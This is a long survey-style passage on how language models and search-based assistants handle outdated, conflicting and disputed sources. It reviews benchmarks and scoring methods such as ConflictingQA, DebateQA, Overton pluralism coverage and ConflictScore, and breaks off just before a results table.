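P has two limits as a measure of how a system handles conflicting sources. First, the prompt contains only one outdated document, so the conflict is between that document and the model's memory. HOH puts both the outdated and current versions in the prompt. Second, like the override rate, P leaves out questions that the model can't answer without documents, and many of those concern recent changes. Without documents, GPT-4o correctly answered all the questions about long-settled medical reversals but only 76% of those about recent ones. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures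 were 100% and 87%.

### Why a date is often not enough

A system could give the model each document's date and let it work out which documents still apply. To test this, Ahmed and colleagues took 50 reversals with a clear changeover date. They kept the old document, the question and the two possible answers the same, and changed only the date on which the model was supposed to be answering. The document was still valid on the earlier date but had expired by the later one, so a model that uses the dates correctly should switch from the old answer to the new one.

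The applicability gap, G, measures how often the model does so:

G = share of old answers while the document is valid − share of old answers after it has expired

Suppose a model gives the old answer to 45 of the 50 questions on the earlier date and to 39 on the later one. Then G = 0.90 − 0.78 = 0.12. A perfect model would score 1, while a model that always follows the document or always ignores it would score 0.

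Ahmed and colleagues compared prompts that gave only the dates with prompts that also stated when the document stopped applying, either in a sentence or in a small table.

| Model | Dates only | Expiry in a sentence | Expiry in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

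The two larger models went from near-failure to near-perfection, probably because the two prompts set different problems. If a question asked in 2024 comes with a document from 2012, the dates show that twelve years have passed, but plenty of advice from 2012 still holds. The model must have learned elsewhere that this advice changed, and when. If the prompt states that the advice applied until 2018, the model only has to compare 2018 with 2024.

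In the larger models, Ahmed and colleagues also copied the internal activity at the answering date from the "valid" prompt into the "expired" prompt, and the response shifted back towards the old answer. Some of the same components took part in ordinary comparisons of dates and numbers, which fits this explanation.

The low scores for dates alone are therefore weaker evidence against the models than they appear, because a model can't infer a reversal from two dates if its training didn't cover it. Missing knowledge probably doesn't fully explain the scores, since the larger models could give the current answer to at least 70% of the recent medical questions. But the test doesn't show whether they could also identify when the current advice replaced the old advice.

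A model may identify a document as outdated and still follow it. Llama 3.1 8B labelled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. In a separate trial, where it was instructed to follow the document, it still abandoned 35 of 53 correct answers.

A date can also mislead a model if it doesn't show when the content last changed. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) studies the collection date, which is when a system fetched a page. Some web-scraping tools supply this date with the text, even though a page fetched today may be ten years old.

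Oh and colleagues gave models two versions of the same Wikipedia page. In one example, the version from August 2024 lists the ice hockey player Jordan Harris with the Columbus Blue Jackets, and the version from July 2025 lists him with the Boston Bruins. The question asks for his team on 16 July 2025. The prompt gives the true date of each version and lists one as collected by the system on 16 July and the other on 17 July. They then swapped the two collection dates and changed nothing else.

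Although the swap should make no difference, five open models gave the newer answer much less often when the older version carried the date that matched the question. Across 595 pages, their accuracy fell by 37.6 to 51.4 points, and Qwen2.5-72B's dropped from 77.1% to 28.3%. In a follow-up on 128 pages, accuracy still fell by 37.9 to 50.8 points when the models were told not to choose by collection date. The effect was small when both collection dates were months after the date in the question.

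GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 lost at most 2.3 points from the swap on those 128 pages. Both models reason before they answer, which may help. Letting Qwen3.5-35B reason first reduced its loss from 30.1 to 11.1 points, but Nemotron-3-Nano, another reasoning model, lost 51.8. Oh and colleagues chose the dates themselves, so their results do not show how often this happens in real systems. Still, the results show that a benchmark that prints "date" beside each source should specify what the date means, because a low score may reflect a confusing label.

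### When the newest source is wrong

A rule to prefer the newest source, a version of which appears in HOH's prompt, fails when a question is about the past. *MMEnterprise-Bench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 1,613 questions about simulated office projects. Its 7,140 messages, emails, slides and other records include old versions alongside the corrections. In one conversation, a deadline moves from 1 September at 20:00 to 2 September at 18:00. A model correctly gave the current deadline, but gave it again when asked for the deadline before the change.

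Other questions in the benchmark involve records that disagree. In one project, a memo corrects a count of interviews from 43 to 34 and adds a new row with the value 23, while another record still shows 32. The question asks for the value in the new row. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most accurate of the ten models overall, answered 34, which is the memo's corrected interview count, not the value in the new row.

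GPT-5.6 Sol's scores depended heavily on how many records it received:

| Type of question | 10 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|
| Find a stated fact | 67.5% | 77.6% |
| Records that disagree | 36.3% | 55.2% |
| Earlier versions and revisions | 32.5% | 56.1% |

Poor handling of conflict explains only part of the lower scores. Across the benchmark, the search step found only 41.3% of the necessary evidence with 10 records and 57.0% with 50, so the model often lacked evidence it needed. Questions that required several records were also harder in general.

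The newest rule can be wrong for a question about the present too. *TimelyRAG* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 12,000 synthetic questions, in Korean, about laws, university regulations, company policies and terms of service. In one example, a university changes its graduation requirements, but students who enrolled before 2021 still follow the old ones. If a student who enrolled in 2020 asks whether a thesis is necessary, the newest rule gives the wrong answer. The newest rule may also have been temporary and expired. For example, a university's notice allowing pass/fail grading during the pandemic may be newer than its ordinary grading policy but no longer apply.

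Nam and colleagues rank documents by how far the date in the question is from the period in which each clause is valid. The distance is zero if the date falls within that period. Otherwise, it is the time to the nearer end of the period. For a clause valid from 2015 to 2021, the distance is zero for a question about 2020 and three years for a question about 2024. Their system combines this distance with other time signals and the text's similarity to the question.

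They measured how high the right documents ranked on a scale from 0 to 1. An ordinary keyword search scored 0.209 and their system scored 0.282. Removing every document with the wrong effective date scored 0.168, which is worse than ignoring dates. Perhaps a strict filter discards the right document if a date or an exception is interpreted wrongly, while a ranking only moves it down. The documents were written for the benchmark with explicit dates and periods, so the gain may be smaller with ordinary web pages.

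Models may answer questions about the past less accurately from an updated page, even when it still contains the old fact. Özer and Yıldız (2025), in *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict*, asked Llama 3.1 70B questions such as which team LeBron James played for in 2014, and gave it either the Wikipedia page from soon after the year in question or the latest version. On questions that the model could answer from memory, it got 83% right with the earlier page and 76% with the latest. When a search step picked out relevant extracts, the difference shrank, with 92% right for the earlier page and 90% for the latest.

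Favouring recent documents still helps when the answer really has changed. Ahmed and colleagues tested a re-ranker, a program that reorders search results before the model sees them. For each question, the collection held one current and two outdated documents, which the program scored as follows:

score = 0.5 × similarity to the question + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the text states that it replaces earlier guidance

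In tests of Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o on law and medicine, the re-ranker with accurate dates lowered the poisoning rate by 4.6 to 10.0 points compared with ranking by similarity alone. The largest drop, for Qwen in law, was from 64% to 54%, so the model still lost more than half of its correct answers. Without dates, the rate fell by 1.0 to 4.0 points in three of the four comparisons and rose by 1.1 points in the other. With wrong dates, the re-ranker never chose the current document.

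This test probably overstates the benefit of the recency rule, because every question concerns a fact that changed and the newest document is always right. It doesn't measure how the rule performs when an older document is still the best source. HOH gives some idea of the rule's drawbacks. When Ouyang and colleagues made their search engine favour recent documents, outdated documents appeared in the top five for 50% of questions instead of 88%, but documents with the current answer also fell from 87% to 70%. A fair test of the rule would mix changed facts with stable ones, questions about the past, and exceptions for particular groups.

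### Gold answers expire too

A benchmark's gold answers can become outdated, like its sources. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 2023 benchmark whose gold answer for the world's most populous country is "China", so a model that correctly answers "India" is marked wrong.

One study took the questions whose answers can change from five popular benchmarks and searched the web for the answers as of July 2025. The gold answer did not match the retrieved one for 24% of these questions in Natural Questions and 64% in BoolQ, with the other three benchmarks in between. Natural Questions and BoolQ both date from 2019, so age alone doesn't explain the difference. Some of the mismatches are probably search errors, because human reviewers found that about one in ten retrieved answers did not accurately reflect the evidence. GPT-4o-mini was marked wrong for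 giving the up-to-date answer on 17% to 24% of the questions, depending on the benchmark.

Benchmarks that supply their own passages can hide outdated gold answers. BoolQ gives the model a passage to read, and the passage may be as old as the gold answer. Without the passages, Qwen2.5-7B agreed with current facts 2.7 points more often than with the gold answers. With the passages, it agreed with the gold answers 12.2 points more often than with current facts. A test of outdated sources that used these gold answers would therefore reward a model for accepting an old passage and penalize it for rejecting it. A similar problem affects the scoring of a system that searches the live web, because better search makes the system more likely to contradict an old gold answer.

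When correct answers change, testers can update the benchmark or attach dates to its answers. The FreshQA team promised to update its answers regularly, and HOH's pipeline produces new ones every month. This keeps the tests current, but scores from March and September then come from different tests. Ahmed and colleagues instead froze a version of their benchmark and recorded the relevant dates, with later changes going into new versions. A dated answer, such as "279 people had visited the International Space Station as of March 2024", stays correct. However, a frozen benchmark works best with a frozen set of documents. If the system searches the live web, it will find pages written after the test's date, and the tester will have to decide whether to count a newer answer as an error.

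## When informed sources disagree, what would a good answer look like, and how is it tested?

Sources can disagree even when none of them is false or outdated. For example, people who know the same facts about a city's traffic can still disagree about whether to close streets to cars. Such a question has no settled answer, so a tester can't grade responses against a gold answer.

When informed sources disagree, researchers test responses in two ways. Some collect a set of reference viewpoints and check how well a response covers them. Others give a model different pages or arguments and measure how its answer changes. The second method needs no reference set, but it shows only what influences the model, not whether the response would help a reader.

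### What makes a page convincing to a model?

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) measured influence with ConflictingQA, a set of 434 yes/no questions such as "Is aspartame linked to cancer?" GPT-4 wrote the questions. For each one, the researchers searched Google for pages asserting either answer, had two models label which answer each page supported, and kept the pages on which the labels agreed. They extracted the most relevant passage from each page and dropped passages that the model under test read differently from the labels, so the size of the set varies by model. For Llama 2, it had 238 questions and 2,208 passages.

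The model gets one passage for "yes" and one for "no", and must answer from them alone. Each pair appears in both orders to cancel out position bias. A passage's win rate is the share of its tests in which the model gives the answer that the passage supports. For example, a passage paired with six opposing passages is tested twelve times, and if the model gives its answer in nine of those tests, its win rate is 0.75.

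Passages that closely resembled the question won more often for every model except GPT-4. Ease of reading made no difference. Wan and colleagues then had a model edit the passages. Adding an opening line saying that the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially, while adding scientific references or making the tone more objective had little effect or lowered it. Wan and colleagues concluded that models rely too much on relevance and largely ignore qualities that people look for.

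That conclusion may be a little harsh. The passages came without web addresses or dates, so a model couldn't tell a regulator from a blog unless the text identified the source. A reference that an editing model inserted isn't new evidence, so ignoring it may be sensible.

On some of the questions, the sources don't really disagree. For the question of whether coral snakes live in Africa, one page describes the Old World species, which do, and another describes the American species, which don't. For the question of whether Florida panthers are close to extinction, one page describes their decline and another their recovery. A good answer to either question would explain the difference, but the test allows only "yes" or "no". Wan and colleagues acknowledge that a system could instead summarise both sides or ask the user to clarify, but they chose to study what happens when it has to decide.

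Newer models that can write full answers to these questions still tend to overstate their claims. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) found that about half the claims in GPT-5.4 Mini's answers to 100 of the questions had pages both supporting and contradicting them. Prompts asking for balance barely changed that share.

### Do supplied arguments change a model's stance?

A question's wording can push a model towards one answer, because models tend to agree with the user. Triedman and Shmatikov (2025), in *MILLSTONE*, criticise ConflictingQA for this and use neutral prompts instead. Their benchmark covers 107 issues from ProCon, a website run by Encyclopaedia Britannica, with 517 arguments for and 498 against. For example, they turned "Is a vegetarian diet better for us and society?" into a choice between the statements that the diet is beneficial and that it is not.

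They first recorded each model's stance without arguments. They then supplied arguments for one side only, three arguments against one, or equal numbers for both sides. Each arrangement ran with six neutral wordings, 15 times each. The score for an issue adds up the changes that reversed the model's usual stance:

open-mindedness = 100 × sum of (weight × change in the share of "pro" answers) ÷ 9

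The weight is 1 for one-sided arguments, 2 for three arguments against one, and 3 for a balanced set. Suppose a model takes the "pro" side 67% of the time when given no arguments, and 14% of the time after reading three "con" arguments and one "pro". The change of 0.53 contributes 2 × 0.53 = 1.06. If no other arrangement reversed its stance, its score on the issue would be 1.06 ÷ 9 × 100, or about 12.

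The five models tested on every issue scored between 5.2 and 7.1 out of 100. These scores look misleadingly low because a model that began fully "pro" and always followed the side with more arguments would score only 33. To reach 100, it would have to change sides even when every argument supported its original stance.

For eight of the nine models, a single opposing argument shifted the model's stance by more than half on at least one issue. For example, when Llama 3.1 405B saw only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, it opposed the law every time. When one argument in favour was added, it opposed the law 6.7% of the time.

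Triedman and Shmatikov don't treat a high or low score as better, and it would be hard to do so. It is reasonable for a person to change their mind after hearing a good argument, but a search system that does the same will adopt the view of whoever gets a page into its results. The prompts also require the model to choose a side, and a response that only set out both positions would count as "other", along with refusals. Without arguments in the prompt, Claude Opus 4 declined to take a side on gun control in 83% of trials, but it stopped refusing once the prompt contained arguments, even balanced ones.

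### Scoring a response against several viewpoints

To judge the response itself, testers need to know which points of view it should cover. *DebateQA* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists them for each of 2,941 questions, some of which come from ConflictingQA. Xu, Qi and colleagues found three to five pages per question on sites with domains such as .gov, .edu and .org. GPT-4 extracted the distinct points of view and expanded each into a "partial answer", using only those pages. Three annotators checked the results and removed 767 partial answers.

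DebateQA has two scores. Dispute Awareness is the share of responses in which an LLM judge finds an acknowledgement that the question is debatable. *DELPHI*, an earlier benchmark from 2023, used a cruder sign, the phrase "As an AI language model". Perspective Diversity measures how well a response covers the partial answers. A small language model reads the response, and the researchers calculate how hard it then is for that model to predict the words of each partial answer:

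perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each token)

If the response already contains a viewpoint, the text expressing it is easier to predict, so its perplexity is lower. The score combines the perplexities of all the partial answers, so a lower score is better. On a sample of 100 questions, its rankings of responses were similar to people's (a correlation of 0.825, where 1 is perfect agreement).

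The main test used 1,000 questions and supplied no documents. The table shows six of the twelve models.

| Model | Average length in tokens | Perspective Diversity (lower is better) | Dispute Awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 434 | 3.07 | 95.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 432 | 3.09 | 94.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 395 | 3.12 | 94.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 252 | 4.09 | 93.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 199 | 4.63 | 85.6% |
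| Qwen2 0.5B | 72 | 6.56 | 79.2% |

All twelve models rank within one place of where they would if ranked by response length in tokens. Longer responses can cover more, so this doesn't make the score wrong, but the score may partly reflect how much each model writes by default. On a sample of 200 questions, a more detailed prompt improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 4.63 to 2.35 and its Dispute Awareness from 86.5% to 98%, so the model could evidently cover more viewpoints than it did with the original prompt.

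A model could also score 100% on Dispute Awareness by calling every question debatable, since every question in the set is supposed to be.

Retrieval helped some models and hurt others. With ten Google results for each of 100 questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score improved from 4.63 to 4.12 (lower is better), while Qwen2 7B's worsened from 3.79 to 5.96. Restricting the search to trusted sites improved the scores of all five models tested. Xu and colleagues attribute this to better sources, but the reference viewpoints came from the same kinds of site, so the restriction also gave the models material closer to what they were scored against.

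### Who decides which viewpoints count?

Any coverage score depends on which viewpoints are listed. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, a 2024 paper on how models should serve people with different values, proposes that a response should cover every reasonable answer within the Overton window, the range of positions acceptable in public debate. It calls this Overton pluralism.

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a public survey to define the range of viewpoints an answer should cover. They recruited 1,208 people, representative of the US population, and gave each person three of 60 questions. Participants wrote their own views, voted on other people's statements, and rated how well responses from eight models represented their views. A program grouped people who voted alike, and each group counted as a viewpoint. A response counted as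 covering a viewpoint if that group's average rating was at least 4 out of 5.

coverage = viewpoints represented ÷ all viewpoints found

On gun control, for example, the participants formed six groups. A response that represented only two of them, the group wanting stricter laws and a group with a mixed position, would score 2 ÷ 6 = 0.33. A weighted version of the score is the share of participants represented, rather than the share of groups. About 61% of participants wanted stricter laws and 5% held the mixed position, so the same response would score about 0.66.

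The eight models averaged 0.39 on the unweighted score, and combining their coverage raised it only to 0.69. On the weighted score, only DeepSeek V3 beat a hypothetical response that satisfied just the largest group on each question. But a low rating doesn't always mean that the response left a view out. Poole-Dayan and colleagues point out that people who share a view may disagree about whether a response represents it, especially in a large group.

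Asking people avoids having a model invent the viewpoints, but with about 60 participants per question on average, a viewpoint held by 5% of them comes from only about three people. The sample is also American, and other countries would probably produce different groups.

A cheaper option is to take opinions from a debating website. For *PERSPECTRA*, Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026) took 762 opinions on 100 topics from Kialo, a moderated site where users organise arguments for and against a claim. GPT-4o then rewrote each opinion in five ways, borrowing style and detail from Reddit comments, which gave 3,810 arguments. The tests built from these measure whether a model can tell viewpoints apart when it reads them.

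In one test, the model reads a paragraph of mixed arguments and counts the distinct opinions. The best of twelve models, QwQ-32B, got the exact number 36.2% of the time. People did so only 44.0% of the time, and their average error was slightly larger than GPT-4o mini's. On the paragraphs that every model got wrong, the most common mistake was counting rewordings of one opinion as separate opinions.

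The human score is the more important result because it suggests that there is often no obvious number of viewpoints to find, and every coverage score depends on that number. Suppose a response gives the case for a policy and omits the case against. If the list of viewpoints has one on each side, the response covers half of it. If the list splits the case in favour into three, the same response covers three quarters, although the reader has learned nothing more.

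In another test, models had to judge which side a paragraph favoured overall. GPT-4o was right 76.4% of the time and people 85.6%. Of the 34 paragraphs that every model got wrong, 20 conceded a point to one side before arguing for the other. Good answers to disputed questions often have this structure, so an LLM judge could misread them too.

Lists of viewpoints can also include some that hardly anyone holds. BERDS, a benchmark introduced in *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives* (2024), tests whether a search engine finds pages on different sides of a question. For most of its Kialo questions, GPT-4 wrote the opposing view by reversing the supplied one, which doesn't guarantee that anyone seriously defends it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, argue that a test of coverage therefore also has to show that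 its viewpoints are valid. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* describes a method that takes viewpoints from real discussions instead. It also reports that models covered fewer views after the user revealed a belief.

### Neutral coverage or false balance?

Even with a perfect list of viewpoints, it isn't clear that a response should treat them all equally. Supporters of neutral coverage want the system to set out every authoritative position and let the reader choose. Critics worry about false balance, which means presenting positions as equally well supported when the evidence strongly favours one.

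One argument for neutral coverage is that a system that answers millions of people and takes a side pushes them all in the same direction, and it has no special authority to do so on questions of value. ConflictingQA and MillStone also give little reason to trust models to weigh evidence, since a sentence about relevance or a single added argument can change the outcome. Finally, the established view is sometimes wrong. Ahmed and colleagues collected 87 reversals in medicine alone, and a system that left out the doubters before such a reversal could have hidden the position that later prevailed.

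Critics reply that readers take the space given to a position as a sign of its support. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this danger in their own benchmark. They warn that a user could read a wide range of views on climate change and conclude that all are equally valid, and that rewarding Dispute Awareness could encourage models to present settled facts as open. For example, the benchmark asks how crop circles form and lists as one viewpoint that extraterrestrials leave them as signs, so a response that explained only the known causes would lose marks for omitting that view.

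Giving every position in the search results equal coverage doesn't prevent manipulation, because a campaign group can get its position covered by publishing enough pages. Neutral coverage also requires judgment, because someone has to decide which positions are authoritative. Xu and colleagues excluded hateful viewpoints, and they concede that relying on official sites probably under-represents dissenting and non-Western views.

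The critics have the better case on factual questions, though mainly against giving each side equal coverage. A response can include a minority position and add that most specialists reject it, which gives the reader a reason for caution. The model often wouldn't have to judge the evidence itself, which supporters of neutrality may object to, because it could report a judgement from a systematic review or a medical guideline and name the source. The system would still have to find a good review, but that is easier than assessing the studies itself.

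Popularity is a poor substitute for such a judgement. Poole-Dayan and colleagues take their definition of a reasonable answer from the *Roadmap*. An answer qualifies if either there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it or a large part of the population agrees with it. That works for their questions, which they chose to bring out differences in values. In medicine, the same rule would accept a popular mistake, and the weighted score would give it more weight the more people believed it.

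On questions of value, the argument for neutral coverage is much stronger, since no study can show how much liberty is worth giving up for safety. But covering more views may not make a response seem neutral. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared models' coverage scores with earlier ratings of political slant, and the models that covered more viewpoints tended to seem more slanted (a correlation of −0.41). The comparison included only seven models, so the pattern could easily be chance.

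### "Should we all get vaccinated?"

In September 2025, Liu and colleagues asked Perplexity, a search-based assistant, this question. It replied that vaccination "is strongly recommended" for everyone. Two of the retrieved documents in their example supported that reply, and two others described exceptions, such as severe allergies and pregnancy.

One person could agree with all four sources, although two seem to favor vaccination and two seem to oppose it. The sources contradict the word "everyone", but a doctor who tells a patient with a severe allergy to avoid a vaccine isn't opposing vaccination. A system built for neutral coverage might report that some experts recommend vaccination and others advise against it. That would badly mislead the reader, even though every word could be traced to a source.

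This is complementary information under the test that Cattan and colleagues gave their annotators. A good response would say that vaccination is recommended for most people, that some people should not have particular vaccines, and that anyone with a relevant condition should ask a doctor. Asking which vaccine the user means would also help, because pregnancy, for example, rules out some vaccines and is a reason to have others.

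The main benchmarks would work badly here. In ConflictingQA and MillStone, the model would have to answer "yes" or "no", and either answer would be wrong for some people. In DebateQA, the misleading answer that reports a split among experts would get full marks for Dispute Awareness, while the accurate answer might get none because it describes no dispute. The accurate answer's coverage score would depend on whether GPT-4 had listed the exceptions as a viewpoint, or had found a page claiming that vaccines do more harm than good.

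The question also contains real disagreements, which the exceptions can obscure. Whether employers should require vaccination depends on values as well as evidence, and MillStone includes this issue. Whether healthy young adults need a particular booster is a research question, and health authorities in different countries may weigh the benefits differently. A system that classifies pages only as "yes" or "no" can't distinguish these disagreements from advice about allergies.

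### Should opinions and research findings share a category?

The CONFLICTS benchmark puts conflicting opinions and conflicting research outcomes in one category and expects the same neutral summary for both. This is practical because the model usually can't settle either kind of dispute, and an annotator without medical training can see that two medical studies disagree but not which is stronger. Many questions also mix the two. For example, whether a city gains from hosting the Olympics depends on economic data and on what residents value.

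Still, the category includes both whether humans are fundamentally good and whether paracetamol works better than a placebo. More trials could answer the paracetamol question, and some existing trials are better than others. A summary that gives a small pilot study the same weight as a large randomised trial misrepresents the evidence, even if its tone is neutral.

Other researchers have also separated matters of opinion from other questions, though not always for the same reason. Triedman and Shmatikov define an issue as a matter of opinion that is not objectively right or wrong, yet their list includes the effects of a vegetarian diet. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), a study of debates, excluded the question of whether humans are the main cause of climate change because participants would need data and research to argue about it, not because scientists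 had settled it.

Findings that look opposed may also be compatible. DebateQA lists three viewpoints on whether birth order influences personality. The first is that it has no meaningful effect on the five broad traits psychologists commonly measure, the second is that it has no effect on four traits, including extraversion, and the third is that firstborns score higher on intelligence. A person could accept all three, so the question would be better classed as complementary, and a response that presented them as competing positions would be wrong.

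To separate research disputes from differences of opinion, a test would need to record more than which side each page takes. The two pages that Wan and colleagues print for the aspartame question show what is missing:

| What to record | What the aspartame pages contain |
|---|---|
| Whether the question is about facts, values or both | A factual question about cancer risk; whether to ban aspartame would also involve values |
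| The kind of evidence for each position | An observational study and animal research on one side; regulators' reviews on the other |
| Whether the sources are independent | Both pages appear to describe the same French study |
| What exactly each finding covers | The reported 13% increase in risk is for artificial sweeteners in general, not aspartame alone |
| Who makes each claim | Trade associations supply several of the quotations in the "no" page |
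| What expert bodies concluded, and when | The World Health Organization's cancer agency was about to list aspartame as "possibly carcinogenic" in 2023 |

The "yes" and "no" labels leave all of this out. They even make it look as if there are two bodies of evidence, when the pages mostly disagree about how to interpret one study that couldn't prove causation.

The test would also need to label how each pair of answers relates, since two may be compatible while a third contradicts both. *Consensus or Conflict?* (Nachshoni, Cattan and colleagues, 2025) provides such labels for questions built from fact-checking datasets. With these labels, the test would catch the birth order mistake, but it wouldn't show which answer has better support. Specialists would have to rate the evidence, and the benchmark would have to date their ratings and report how often they disagreed.

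With those records, a tester could keep the positions the same and change only the strength of the evidence, for example by replacing a small observational study with a large trial. A good response should then shift its emphasis towards the better-supported position on a research question, but change little on a question purely about values. The edits in ConflictingQA come close to this design, but they change how a passage presents its case rather than the quality of its evidence.

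## How can a score show whether an answer acknowledges disagreement?

Coverage scores need a list of viewpoints for every question, and people often disagree about how many there are. Some researchers avoid the list by comparing a response directly with the sources the model received, but most checks of this kind can't detect disagreement because they were designed for sources that agree.

### Why a one-sided answer can get full marks

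Many checks of long responses follow a method from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. They split a response into atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each, and look for support in a knowledge source:

FActScore = facts that the knowledge source supports ÷ all facts in the response

The definition assumes that the knowledge source doesn't contradict itself. This was reasonable for Min and colleagues' test, where models wrote biographies and Wikipedia was the source. Even there, one of the 30 errors they examined involved an article that was inconsistent about how many awards a director had won. They warn that the score doesn't suit debatable facts or sources that often conflict.

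Search results often conflict. If a checker treats all the web pages as one source and accepts a claim when any page supports it, the pages that contradict the claim don't affect the score. Perplexity's reply that vaccination "is strongly recommended" for everyone would get a perfect score, because two of the four documents supported it. When the pages are evenly split, a firm "yes" and a firm "no" could both score 100%.

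Some later checkers are stricter. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) calls a claim inconclusive if some search results support a part of it and others contradict the same part. It counts inconclusive claims as unsupported, along with claims for which the search found no evidence. The prompt in *ElementCheck* (2026) similarly labels disputed claims "not enough evidence". Under these rules, a one-sided answer loses marks, but the score can't distinguish a disputed claim from an invented one. This made little difference in *VERISCORE*, where annotators found only 7 disputed claims among 320, but it would matter much more on questions chosen because people disagree.

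For debate questions, *DeepTRACE* (2025) uses a simpler check. An answer counts as one-sided if it lacks either "pro" or "con" statements, and a one-sided answer with a confidence score of 5 also counts as overconfident. This catches the worst cases, but an answer with three paragraphs on one side and one sentence on the other would pass.

### Counting the disputed claims

Liu and colleagues designed ConflictScore to show when sources disagree about what a response asserts. A language model first splits the response into claims. It then compares each claim with each source separately and labels the source as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. Two scores summarise the labels, and lower is better for both:

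CS-C = claims with at least one supporting and one contradicting source ÷ all claims

CS-R = average over all claims of: contradicting sources ÷ (supporting + contradicting sources)

Suppose a response makes three claims and the model received four sources:

| Claim | Supporting sources | Contradicting sources | Conflicted? | Contradicting share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 1 | Yes | 0.25 |
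| Second | 2 | 2 | Yes | 0.50 |
| Third | 4 | 0 | No | 0 |

Two of the three claims are conflicted, so CS-C = 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67. The average contradicting share is (0.25 + 0.50 + 0) ÷ 3, so CS-R = 0.25. A checker that accepts any claim with some support would score this response 100%.

A model can't change its sources, but it can word its claims more carefully. A source that supports only part of a claim still counts as supporting it, so a claim that mentions exceptions can gain support from both sides. If Perplexity's reply had mentioned the exceptions, all four documents would have supported it and both scores would have been zero. ConflictScore therefore handles the vaccination question better than DebateQA does.

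CS-R also depends on which side a one-sided answer takes. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a model states that IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system, is not fundamentally more secure than IPv4. One document supports this claim and five contradict it, so CS-C is 1 and CS-R is 0.83. If the model had firmly stated the opposite and the labels had switched, CS-C would still be 1, but CS-R would fall to 0.17. An answer can therefore improve its CS-R by siding with the majority, without acknowledging the minority.

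CS-C has a different gap, because it counts a claim as conflicted only if at least one source supports it. It leaves out claims that every source contradicts and invented claims that no source mentions. A tester would also need to report a factuality score, since a model could otherwise lower its CS-C by making things up.

### Can a model label the conflicts correctly?

Both scores depend on the labels, so Liu and colleagues tested the labelling on ConflictBench. They built its 2,293 items from existing datasets, including the planted false documents of ContraQA and MacNoise and the disputed questions of ConflictingQA. Each item has a claim and some documents, and the model must label whether the documents conflict over the claim. When Gemini 3.5 Flash did the labelling, 98% of the conflicts it reported were real, and it found 90% of the conflicts, for an F1 score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect.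 GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 did about as well.

However, many of the items without a conflict are easy. Outside ConflictingQA, such an item typically has one document that supports the claim and two random documents about other questions. The pages in ConflictingQA all address the same question, so false alarms are more likely. Claude Haiku 4.5 reported a conflict in 29% of the 79 ConflictingQA items that had none, and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16%.

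ConflictBench also doesn't test the scores themselves. Nobody asked readers whether responses with a lower CS-C or CS-R actually acknowledge disagreement better.

### When a balanced report scores badly

Liu and colleagues then scored reports written by three models. They gave each model conflicting passages on 100 disputed questions from ConflictingQA and asked for a three-paragraph report on each question's main subject. One prompt didn't mention conflict, a second advised the model to hedge and consider all perspectives, and a third gave detailed rules, such as attributing information to its source and avoiding definite claims unless the sources agreed. The table shows the average CS-C.

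| Model | No mention of conflict | Brief advice | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.502 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.527 | 0.510 | 0.512 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.539 | 0.520 | 0.558 |

The instructions barely changed the scores, and Qwen did worst with the most detailed ones. CS-R also changed little, falling from 0.146 to 0.141 for GPT-5.4 Mini. The metric may be partly responsible for these small changes, so they don't necessarily mean that models ignore requests for balance.

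The detailed rules encourage sentences of the form "A reports X; B reports Y", which can be a careful way to describe a dispute. When ConflictScore splits such a sentence, each half gives only one side, and the sources on the other side contradict it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suspect that it contributed to the results.

For example, suppose a model receives four pages on whether infinite scrolling is good web design, two in favour and two against. It could word its answer in three ways:

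| Answer | Claims and labels | CS-C | CS-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Infinite scrolling is good design." | One claim: 2 support, 2 contradict | 1 | 0.5 |
| "Two sites say it is good design; two say it is bad design." | Two claims: 2 support and 2 contradict each | 1 | 0.5 |
| "It works well in some ways but badly in others." | One claim: all 4 support at least part | 0 | 0 |

The second answer gives the most information about the dispute but scores no better than the first, which hides it. The third gets perfect scores without identifying who disagrees or about what. In practice, the scores depend on how the model splits the response and interprets the resulting claims. Liu and colleagues suggest merging related statements before scoring, which would help with the second answer.

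The experiment also has no balanced reports written by people from the same passages, which would show how low a good report can score. Without them, it's hard to say whether a CS-C of 0.5 is poor. The low CS-R values suggest that the models didn't often side with a small minority, since most of the sources that addressed a typical disputed claim supported it.

### Using the conflicts as feedback

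ConflictScore may still help improve answers. Liu and colleagues tried this on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that can lead models to repeat common misconceptions. Each question had two options, and the model received the top ten Google results. If ConflictScore showed that the sources disagreed about the model's first answer, the model was given the conflicting evidence and answered again. In a control condition, the prompt included an instruction to watch for contradictions, but the model answered only once.

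The last two columns below cover only the questions on which ConflictScore found a conflict.

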